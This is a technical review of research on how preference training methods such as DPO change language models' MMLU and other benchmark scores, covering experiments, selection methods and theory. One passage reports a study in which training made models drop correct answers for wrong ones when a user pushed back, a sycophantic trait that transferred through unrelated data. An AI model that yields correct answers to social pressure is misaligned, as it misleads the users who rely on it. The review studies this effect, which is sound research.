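| None | 62.9 | 57.8 | 71.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 61.8 | 54.0 | 65.7 | 56.1 |
| DPO on pairs | 64.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 6.1 points, while DPO on the same chosen answers did not lower it. The smaller model's gain of 1.1 points is probably real, but the larger model's gain of 0.2 is noise. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training on a contrast between answers protects a model from weak answers than that it raises knowledge scores. Arena ratings also reflect chat quality more than knowledge. The remaining answers included some by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which may have learned facts that a 3-billion-parameter model has not.

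In a stricter experiment, the chosen answers contained no facts new to the model, because it had written them itself. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.0%. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 63.2.

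### New answers to the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 prompts

MMLU scores rose more when the team replaced the answers in the Tülu 3 data. In each new dataset, one small model wrote every chosen answer and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one, with no judge comparing the answers.

| Answers, chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own MMLU | MMLU after DPO | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
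| Starting model | – | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.7 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 62.9 | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 69.5 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 69.8 | 63.0 |

Training on the best small-model pairs gave an MMLU score within 0.4 points of training on the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers higher (4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 for those by Qwen 2.5 3B). However, Qwen 2.5 3B scores higher on MMLU than the starting model, so the other two small-model datasets are better evidence for the hypothesis.

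A preference for longer answers probably does not explain these gains. The chosen answers by Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. The rejected average may be inflated, though, because the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

The team tuned learning rate, $\beta$ and dataset size for each dataset, then tried five random seeds for its best configuration. This selection probably inflates the scores slightly, but the Tülu 3 team also picked its released model from several seeds. The gain also depended on the method. Training on the best small-model pairs brought MMLU to 67.8% with SimPO and 69.4% with DPO.

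The comparison on OLMo 2 7B is more informative, because the model's original preference data had broad prompts but produced no clear MMLU gain. Geng and colleagues measured 61.9% on MMLU after training on the original pairs, and 62.9% after training on pairs of answers that Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B wrote to prompts from the same dataset. The original answers therefore seem to have limited the score more than the prompts did, although the one-point difference is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

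### How large the quality gap needs to be

To find out how much contrast helps, the team built 21 datasets from 100,000 Tülu 3 prompts, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team measured each pair's quality gap as the difference between the two models' average scores.

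Average performance on the 11 tests rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same curve, past the point where it flattens, which may explain why much cheaper pairs matched that data. The plateau is in the average, so MMLU scores alone might level off earlier, later or not at all.

Three pairings departed from the pattern. Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B helped less than its gap predicted, probably because the chosen answers were much worse than what the starting model could write. Training on 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B made the model worse, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than the model's own, lowering the rejected one's probability suppresses good behaviour. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 32B over 14B also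 pairs two strong models and did not make the model worse.

The Olmo 3 team found a similar limit. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made its Think model worse, but the same text helped as the chosen answers in pairs with much worse rejected answers. Using better models to write answers did not help until the team also made the rejected answers worse. These improvements were in overall performance. MMLU stayed flat on both Think models after the preference stage, so a large quality gap between chosen and rejected answers does not guarantee a higher knowledge score.

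### Whether the chosen answer matters more than the gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve, that the rejected answers often matter little, and that a larger quality gap between the two helps mainly because the chosen answers tend to be better when the gap is larger.

The disagreement is partly about which model writes the rejected answers. Suppose one source writes every chosen answer, with probabilities $p_w(y\mid x)$, and another writes every rejected answer, with probabilities $p_l(y\mid x)$. With unlimited data, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

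$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model writes the rejected answers, $p_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the result is $p_w$. The trained model can then do no better than the chosen answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses this special case to support its argument.

Training can raise accuracy when the rejected answers come from a weaker source. For example, the starting model might get a question right 60% of the time, while the chosen answers are right 50% of the time and the rejected ones 25%. With $\beta$ at 1, the right answer gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.5/0.25 = 1.2$ and the wrong one $0.4 \times 0.5/0.75 = 0.27$, so the trained model is right 82% of the time. If the starting model had written the rejected answers, the trained model would be right only 50% of the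 time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula indicates the direction of the change but not its size.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports MMLU results that separate the two explanations. In each run, the team trained the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the same prompts with answers from a different pair of models. On MMLU, each model could write at most 16 tokens, and an answer with no readable letter counted as wrong. The last column below excludes those answers from the total.

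| Qwen3 models, chosen over rejected | MMLU | No readable letter | Correct among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.3 | 1.9% | 57.4 |
| 32B over 14B | 56.7 | 1.4% | 57.5 |
| 32B over 4B | 57.8 | 0.4% | 58.0 |
| 32B over 0.6B | 57.7 | 0.1% | 57.7 |
| 14B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 0.0% | 57.6 |
| 4B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 0.1% | 57.7 |
| 4B over 14B | 53.7 | 6.8% | 57.6 |
| 0.6B over 4B | 41.4 | 11.4% | 46.7 |
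| 0.6B over 32B | 39.3 | 21.3% | 50.0 |
| 0.6B over 14B | 27.9 | 42.9% | 48.8 |

When the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected answers, using the 4B, 14B or 32B model for the chosen answers made no difference to the score. Replacing the 14B model with a weaker one for the rejected answers raised the score by about a point when the 32B model wrote the chosen answers. On this test, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen answers, at least once those answers were reasonably good.

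But most of the gain came from more answers being readable. The starting model was already right on 57.4% of its readable answers, and no pairing raised that by more than 0.7 points. This adjustment is rough, since the unreadable answers may have been to harder or easier questions than average. Still, it suggests that the larger gap mostly taught the model to state a letter promptly.

SFT on the chosen answers from the full Olmo 3 preference dataset worked just as well here, bringing MMLU to 58.0% with no unreadable answers. By contrast, extra SFT made the Think model worse.

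Training on reversed pairs lowered scores much more than training on correctly ordered pairs raised them. When the model was trained to prefer the 0.6B model's answers, its scores fell by 15 to 28 points, partly because it adopted that model's wordy style and ran out of tokens. Accuracy also fell by 7 to 11 points among the readable answers, so the change in style doesn't fully explain the drop.

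In the same experiment, one behaviour clearly transferred without any matching prompts. The team challenged each model after a correct MMLU answer, for example by telling it that it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to an incorrect one. The starting model switched about 12% of the time. The rate rose to more than a third after training that preferred the 32B model's answers to the 0.6B model's, and fell to 0.6% when the preference was reversed. Only 11 examples in the Olmo 3 preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer. The larger Qwen model switches under such challenges far more often than the smaller one, and the trained model learned this difference from their answers to unrelated prompts.

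### A wider gap on mathematics prompts

Nearly all of these experiments used broad prompts, but in *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model only on mathematics problems. The 3-billion-parameter model s1-3B wrote every rejected answer. The chosen answers came from six models of increasing ability, from s1-7B to a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron.

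Mathematics scores hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already too good at mathematics to gain much more. Scores rose steadily with the gap on tests in other areas, namely MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems from mathematics, physics and engineering.

A judge model also scored the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as factuality and coherence (whether each step follows from the last). The average gap in coherence grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with the largest Nemotron. Coherent reasoning is useful on many kinds of exam, so a model could plausibly learn it from mathematics and use it elsewhere.

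This experiment is the most direct evidence that contrast between chosen and rejected answers can raise an MMLU-like score without broad prompts. But many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation, so the gain may not extend to history or law. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of contrast from that of better chosen answers, because the rejected answers always came from the same model and the chosen answers improved whenever the contrast increased.

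A second experiment by the same team tested whether the gap has to be about correctness. They paired one model's answers to 3,500 problems in all four combinations of right and wrong.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | MMLU-Pro and TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

On mathematics, all four combinations scored between 71.9% and 73.0%, above the starting model's score of about 71.1%. Even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised the score slightly, though the differences in the table are small enough to be chance. A wrong solution in mathematics may still contain mostly sound reasoning, while a wrong answer about anatomy may contain nothing useful. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether correct facts matter for recall.

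### Losses from HH-RLHF

Training on preference pairs can also lower general ability, and some pairs lower it much more than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, studied this with HH-RLHF, which lowered MMLU the most in the comparison of 14 datasets. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the dataset's 43,835 pairs about helpfulness. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs for which the model assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

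| Training data | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval | GSM8K | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.78 | 80.55 | 83.62 | 66.46 | 84.91 | 61.64 |
| All pairs | 66.22 | 70.68 | 81.57 | 62.80 | 76.27 | 65.40 |
| Random 5% | 68.22 | 80.20 | 83.11 | 59.15 | 83.17 | 64.80 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 68.46 | 78.48 | 82.85 | 64.63 | 85.60 | 66.25 |

Training on the full dataset lowered the model's score by 2.6 points on MMLU, 9.9 on IFEval and 8.6 on GSM8K. Training on the pairs about harmlessness instead lowered its MMLU score by 3.1 points. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct lost only half a point with either set, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

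The training was also unusually heavy, with a learning rate five times the one used for Olmo 3 7B and three passes through the data instead of one. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, so its chosen answers are probably much worse than what Llama 3.1 can write. In the experiments with Qwen answers, much weaker chosen answers also limited the benefit.

### Three warning signs in a preference pair

Kim and colleagues looked for features that identify harmful pairs before training. One is the reference margin, which measures how strongly the starting model already favours the chosen answer:

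$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

If the margin is large and positive, the model already has the preference, and further updates change its parameters for little benefit. DPO still makes these updates because it initially gives every pair equal weight. If the margin is large and negative, training must reverse a strong existing preference, which may also require large parameter changes.

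A difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers is another warning sign. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer has more influence. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The gap in the DPO loss grows by $300 \times 0.02 - 100 \times 0.02 = 4$, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

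The remaining feature is similarity to general-ability data, including MMLU questions. The team measured this with TF–IDF, which represents each text by its words and gives extra weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. They compared each prompt and chosen answer with a sample of the general data. They argue that training on similar texts updates the same parameters, so it is more likely to interfere with existing abilities.

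To test each feature, the team sorted HH-RLHF by risk, divided it into five equal groups and trained a separate model on each group. In the table, loss is the average drop on the five general tests, and gain is the rise in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Risk group | Margin, loss | Margin, gain | Length, loss | Length, gain | Similarity, loss | Similarity, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
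| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

The reference margin is the best predictor of loss, and most of its effect comes from the riskiest fifth of the data. Losses also tend to grow with the difference in length, but less regularly.

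BALIGN, the team's selection method, scales the three risks to a common range, adds them with adjustable weights and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Training on these pairs nearly eliminated the average drop in general test scores and raised preference accuracy more than training on the full dataset did.

For MMLU, though, training on less data explains most of the benefit. Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided 2.0 of the 2.6 points lost, and BALIGN scored only 0.24 points higher than random selection, which is within the noise. On Qwen, BALIGN scored 72.89% on MMLU, slightly below the 73.02% from the full helpfulness data. Its advantage over random selection on Llama's general average comes mostly from HumanEval, where the difference is nine programming problems. BALIGN did not raise MMLU above the starting score on either model, and it is more convincing as a way to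 learn preferences from few pairs than as a way to protect MMLU scores.

### Does similarity to exam data help or harm?

BALIGN penalizes pairs that resemble general-ability data, whereas the coverage explanation implies that developers should seek them out. The most similar pairs did not cause the largest losses, contrary to what the interference argument predicts. The average loss was 0.95 points in the least similar group and 0.85 in the most similar, with no upward trend between them.

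The gain in preference accuracy fell from 3.80 points to 1.67 as similarity rose. Kim and colleagues treat similarity as a sign that a model will learn little about preferences from a pair, not as a predictor of forgetting. When they left similarity out of BALIGN, Llama's gain in preference accuracy on the helpfulness data fell from 4.61 points to 2.39. Avoiding exam-like pairs may therefore make sense for a developer who wants a model to learn the preferences in HH-RLHF, but these results give no reason to avoid them for the sake of MMLU.

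The results don't support the coverage explanation either, since even the most similar group lowered the general average. But this is a weak test of coverage. HH-RLHF consists of conversations with an assistant, so even its most exam-like fifth may contain little law, medicine or physics. The measure also counts shared words, so it can miss shared subjects. A user's question about a dispute with a landlord could draw on the same law as an exam question but share almost no distinctive words with it.

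## Theory of how preference training carries over to other questions

Whether training on a chat pair raises or lowers an exam score depends on how much the chat and exam text rely on the same parameters. Kim and colleagues estimated this overlap from shared words, but a formula gives it directly for a single small training step. The formula implies that most chat pairs barely affect most exam questions, which is consistent with the flat MMLU scores in the dataset comparisons. Other theoretical results concern how far a model can drift from its starting point, which answers the training data must include, and what a model can learn from rankings alone.

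### One DPO update

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. To find the update, one needs the gradient of this loss, written $\nabla_\theta$, which lists how fast it changes with each of the model's parameters. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m$. The starting model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of $\nabla_\theta m$. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected answer's. The result is then the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues published with the method:

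$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left[g_w - g_l\right]$$

Each update moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when $\beta m$ reaches 1, and 0.05 when it reaches 3, so a pair has little effect once the model has learned it. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could cause the model's output to degenerate.

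The parts that the two answers' gradients share cancel inside the bracket, so training on a pair mainly teaches the model the difference between the answers rather than the subject of the prompt. In the earlier example about autumn leaves, that difference was the number of paragraphs.

### The effect of one update on an exam question

Under option scoring, a model gets question $q$ right if it gives the correct letter $c$ a higher probability than the strongest wrong letter $k$. The answer margin measures by how much:

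$$M(q) = \log \pi_\theta(c\mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(k\mid q)$$

A positive margin means a right answer. One update on a chat pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the margin by approximately

$$\Delta M(q) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta M(q),\; g_w - g_l\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner product is large when the pair and the question depend on the same parameters in the same way, near zero when they depend on different ones, and negative when the update favours the wrong letter. The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate for small steps of plain gradient descent. Developers normally use optimizers that rescale each entry, which changes the numbers but not the basic idea.

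In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive a general formula, covering several training methods, for how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. The effect depends on the model's current predictions, the similarity of the two examples' gradients, and the strength and direction of the loss. They illustrate this with a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training on a picture of a 4 also makes the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly changes its answer for a digit that looks different.

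For example, suppose a model has three parameters, the bracket in the DPO gradient is $(2, 1, 0)$, $\eta\beta$ is 0.02 and the weight is 0.5. Each inner product is then multiplied by $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$.

| | Gradient of the margin | Inner product with (2, 1, 0) | Change per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training pair itself | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.05 |
| A related exam question | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.03 |
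| A nearly unrelated exam question | (0.1, −0.1, 2) | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Suppose the model assigns 46% probability to the wrong letter and 41% to the right one on both exam questions. Both margins are then $\log(0.41/0.46)$, or −0.115. Four such updates would correct the model's answer to the related question, while the nearly unrelated one would need more than a hundred. If the model had assigned 99% to the wrong letter and 0.5% to the right one, the margin would be −5.3, and even the related question would need about 180 updates at full strength.

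Small effects can add up if they point the same way, because a real dataset has tens of thousands of pairs. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 61,000. If each pair moved a margin by 0.001 in a random direction, the total change would typically be only about $0.001 \times \sqrt{61{,}000} \approx 0.25$. If 51% of the pairs pushed towards the right letter and 49% against it, the total would average about 1.2. Both figures ignore the shrinking weight. A weak tendency common to all the pairs, such as a habit of answering in a certain format, can therefore matter more than a few hundred pairs on the subject of the question.

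Experiments by Ren and Sutherland suggest that much of what such pairs share is style. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on samples of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and tracked how learning one answer changed the probability of others. The models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their meanings differed.

Two texts can share few words and still have similar gradients, for example because they share a style. This weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that a preference pair with an unusual vocabulary has a gradient nearly at right angles to those of general-ability data.

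### Why small shifts flip few answers

An MMLU score depends only on whether each question's margin is above or below zero, so most shifts in a margin leave the score unchanged. Suppose the margins of all 14,042 questions follow a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 3. The model then answers 62% of the questions correctly, and only about 2.5% have margins between −0.1 and 0.1.

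If chat training shifted every margin at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 360 answers would flip. Roughly half would go from wrong to right and the rest from right to wrong, so the score would typically change by little more than 0.1 points. A shift of only 0.1 towards the right letter on every question would raise the score by 1.3 points. The flat results of Ivison and colleagues look like the effect of random shifts. The 2.3-point gain of Tülu 3 8B without written reasoning requires something closer to a consistent shift towards right answers across many questions.

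The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has no such threshold, because its score changes whenever the probabilities do. It also compares full sentences, which are closer to chat answers than single letters are. The theory therefore predicts larger score changes on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, and nearly every study has found them.

### Where the probability goes

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a "squeezing effect". When training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever output was already most likely.

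For example, a model might give four possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. One large training step (step size 1) that pushes down only the last word changes them to 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third words lose probability even though the step didn't target them. If one of them belonged to the chosen answer, that answer would become less likely unless training also pushed it up enough to compensate.

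In one DPO run, every tracked type of answer became less probable, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to training against rejected answers, which makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature.

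As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland applied SFT to both answers before DPO, so that the rejected answer was no longer so unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons against a normally trained model's with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude.

Squeezing makes a model more confident in its first choice without changing that choice. If it carried over to the answer letters of an exam question, it would not change a score based on which letter the model rates most probable. It could still harm written answers, where an overconfident model may start repeating phrases.

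### What the penalty for leaving the starting model protects

The PPO objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and one might expect this to protect exam scores. But the penalty is an average over the training prompts:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

The average divergence does not show whether the model has changed a lot on one kind of prompt. If the divergence is 0.1 on 90% of the prompts and 5 on the other 10%, the average is 0.59, the same as if it were 0.59 on every prompt. The average also does not include exam questions that are absent from $D$. The only limit on how far the model's answers to those questions can move is that they depend on the same parameters as its answers to the training prompts.

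This may be why mixing in pretraining text, which covers many more subjects than the prompts did, protected InstructGPT better than a stronger penalty.

DPO constrains the model even less. Its loss compares the model with its starting point only on the two written answers in each pair, so the model can change freely on other answers to the same prompt. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can fit the DPO data well and still have an infinite KL divergence from the starting model. With PPO, if the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the average divergence over the prompts cannot exceed $2R/\beta$.

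They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on answers the model writes during training. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, HyPO cut the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, HyPO also gave better chat scores than DPO.

The Llama model's MMLU score barely changed under either method. It was 65.68% before training, 65.82% after DPO and 65.74% after HyPO. This was a mild test because both methods trained only the last four layers of the network, which limited how much they could change the model.

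### Two meanings of coverage

In discussions of preference data, "coverage" can refer to prompts or to answers. Prompt coverage, as in the experiments on training subjects, depends on whether the data includes questions on subjects such as law, medicine or history. Answer coverage depends on whether the data includes the range of answers a model might write to a given prompt. A dataset with one prompt and a million varied answers would have excellent answer coverage and almost no prompt coverage.

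The theorems of Song and colleagues concern answer coverage. They assume that the starting model writes the answers in the data. Their strong condition, global coverage, requires that for every possible model $\pi$

$$\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts and $C$ is a constant. In words, the starting model must have a reasonable chance of writing any answer that any other model might write. The condition $\rho(x)>0$ restricts this to prompts that can occur in training, so the inequality is silent about all others.

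If global coverage holds, DPO falls short of the best possible model by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the rewards that DPO implicitly learns. Without global coverage, DPO can do arbitrarily badly even when this error is very small. PPO needs the ratio to stay bounded only for models within a limited KL divergence of the starting model, which is a weaker condition, because the penalty on its own answers keeps PPO in that region.

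The proof for DPO uses three possible answers, and the starting model can produce only two of them. Suppose a model's implied rewards for those two answers are each too low by 0.01, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their probabilities then add to $e^{-0.01/0.1}$, or 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which nobody has rated.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO training would arrive at such a model. They show that DPO can fail even when the starting model covers every answer equally, because a real network has too few parameters to adjust each answer separately. Their example uses a one-parameter model and three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable.

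Suppose almost all the training comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO then raises the parameter to favour the first. With $\beta$ at 2, the probabilities go from a third each to 51%, 19% and 31%. The second answer, which is the best, loses almost half its probability, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88, even though every comparison in the data ranked its two answers correctly. DPO would have given a different result with a different mix of comparisons.

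This is more relevant to prompt coverage, because it shows that the most common content in a dataset can change answers that rarely appear in it. It predicts that an unbalanced mixture can do harm, as when code-only data lowered Llama's knowledge scores, but not that a balanced mixture will add knowledge.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even when that answer is missing from the data, provided the reward depends on a set of features and the data varies enough in all of them. A model might learn from other answers that accuracy and clarity are both good, and then favour an unseen answer that has more of each. For this to help on MMLU, chat pairs would have to vary in the same features that separate right from wrong exam answers. The theorem does not include separate prompts, so it does not show whether they do.

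A later paper, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explains why fresh answers can help. It reports that when a model repeatedly trains with DPO on its own new answers, each round improves the coverage of the next round's data. Coverage here again refers to answers. Fresh answers have not shown an advantage in knowledge scores so far, since PPO did no better than DPO on MMLU in the direct comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

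### A theorem about the gap between two teachers

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their delta learning hypothesis for logistic regression, which chooses between two labels and is much simpler than a language model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the sign of $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ determines the correct label, where $\theta^*$ is an ideal set of parameters. A student with parameters $\theta_0$ trains on pairs of labels. A teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen labels and a less accurate teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected ones.

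Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. A model with cosine $\alpha$ has an accuracy of $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, so a smaller angle means a better model. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Errors that both teachers share cancel in this difference. Because the chosen teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, the direction $v$ points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are poor. The theorem's condition is

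$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. The product on the left is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The inner product measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own.

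If $\kappa$ is positive and $d$ is large enough, a suitable learning rate and number of steps will make the student more accurate with high probability, even if it started out better than both teachers. Random errors are nearly at right angles in high dimensions, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would meet it if $d$ exceeds 2,000.

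However, the guaranteed improvement can be very small. If the errors in that example are exactly at right angles, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training far beyond that point would lower it towards 57%, because the student would end up copying the direction $v$, including its errors.

The theorem covers answer contrast but not transfer from chat to MMLU subjects such as law, because it assumes that the student's training and test inputs come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, but language models learn from much of the same internet text and often share misconceptions. The value of $\kappa$ is smaller when the chosen answer repeats the student's mistake and larger when the rejected answer contains it.

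The experiments only partly match the theorem. Scores rose with the quality gap at first but then levelled off, and two pairings of very strong models made the student worse. Geng and colleagues note that tuning a language model is more complex than logistic regression.

### What rankings leave out

A preference label records which answer is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) argues that a model needs this missing information to learn good reasoning habits. The paper describes a pretrained model as a collection of strategies and post-training as learning which one to use for each question.

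Suppose a model has two strategies and cannot tell in advance which questions are hard. The numbers give the usefulness of each strategy's answers:

| Strategy | Easy questions (8 of 10) | Hard questions (2 of 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Check and revise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Checking an answer before responding is better on average. But a judge who compares responses question by question prefers the direct answer eight times out of ten, because in those cases it is just as correct and shorter. Training on those labels teaches the model to answer directly.

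Zhao and colleagues prove that no training algorithm can avoid this problem in general. For any pretrained model with $n$ strategies, there is some measure of usefulness on which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes far more possible questions than strategies, but it holds even with unlimited, error-free preference labels on fresh answers. Switching from DPO to PPO would therefore not remove the limit. This is a worst-case result, and the gap may be much smaller on typical tasks.

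Surprisingly, noisy labels can help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges choose almost at random between two answers of nearly equal quality. In the example, they would choose the direct answer 52% of the time on easy questions and 29% on hard ones. That is 48% overall, so they would prefer checking. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify whether real judges behave this way, and they show that the problem remains under a different form of the model.

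They also tested whether judges tend to reject answers that recheck their own steps. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to reconsider its steps. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Pro, chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. This supports the mechanism, although the test was small, used only one judge model and did not include training on the judge's choices.

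The theory suggests that preference data should help less with reasoning than rewards for correct answers do. Mathematics scores in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes fit this only loosely, since the preference stage often raised them by ten points or more before RLVR. Many chosen answers in those datasets came from strong models that reason carefully, so the labels may have rewarded careful reasoning more often than the example assumes. A small amount of scored data would also reduce the problem. In the same framework, a number of scores proportional to $(\log n)^2$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

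### Style, format and knowledge from pretraining

The idea that post-training selects among existing abilities appeared earlier in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* applied SFT to a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference training, and obtained a capable chat assistant. If the hypothesis is right, preference training on chat data should leave the model's knowledge unchanged, and any gain on MMLU should come from better use of that knowledge.

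*Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* gives some evidence, from controlled text examples, that fine-tuning mainly changes the probabilities a model assigns to particular topics and styles. New factual knowledge accounted for only a small part of the change. Models learned style quickly, mostly at the beginning of a text, whereas facts took longer and needed more of the model's capacity. One pass through a set of chat pairs is therefore much better suited to teaching tone than a subject such as anatomy. This is consistent with the Tülu 3 models' PopQA scores, which stayed level or fell while their MMLU scores rose.

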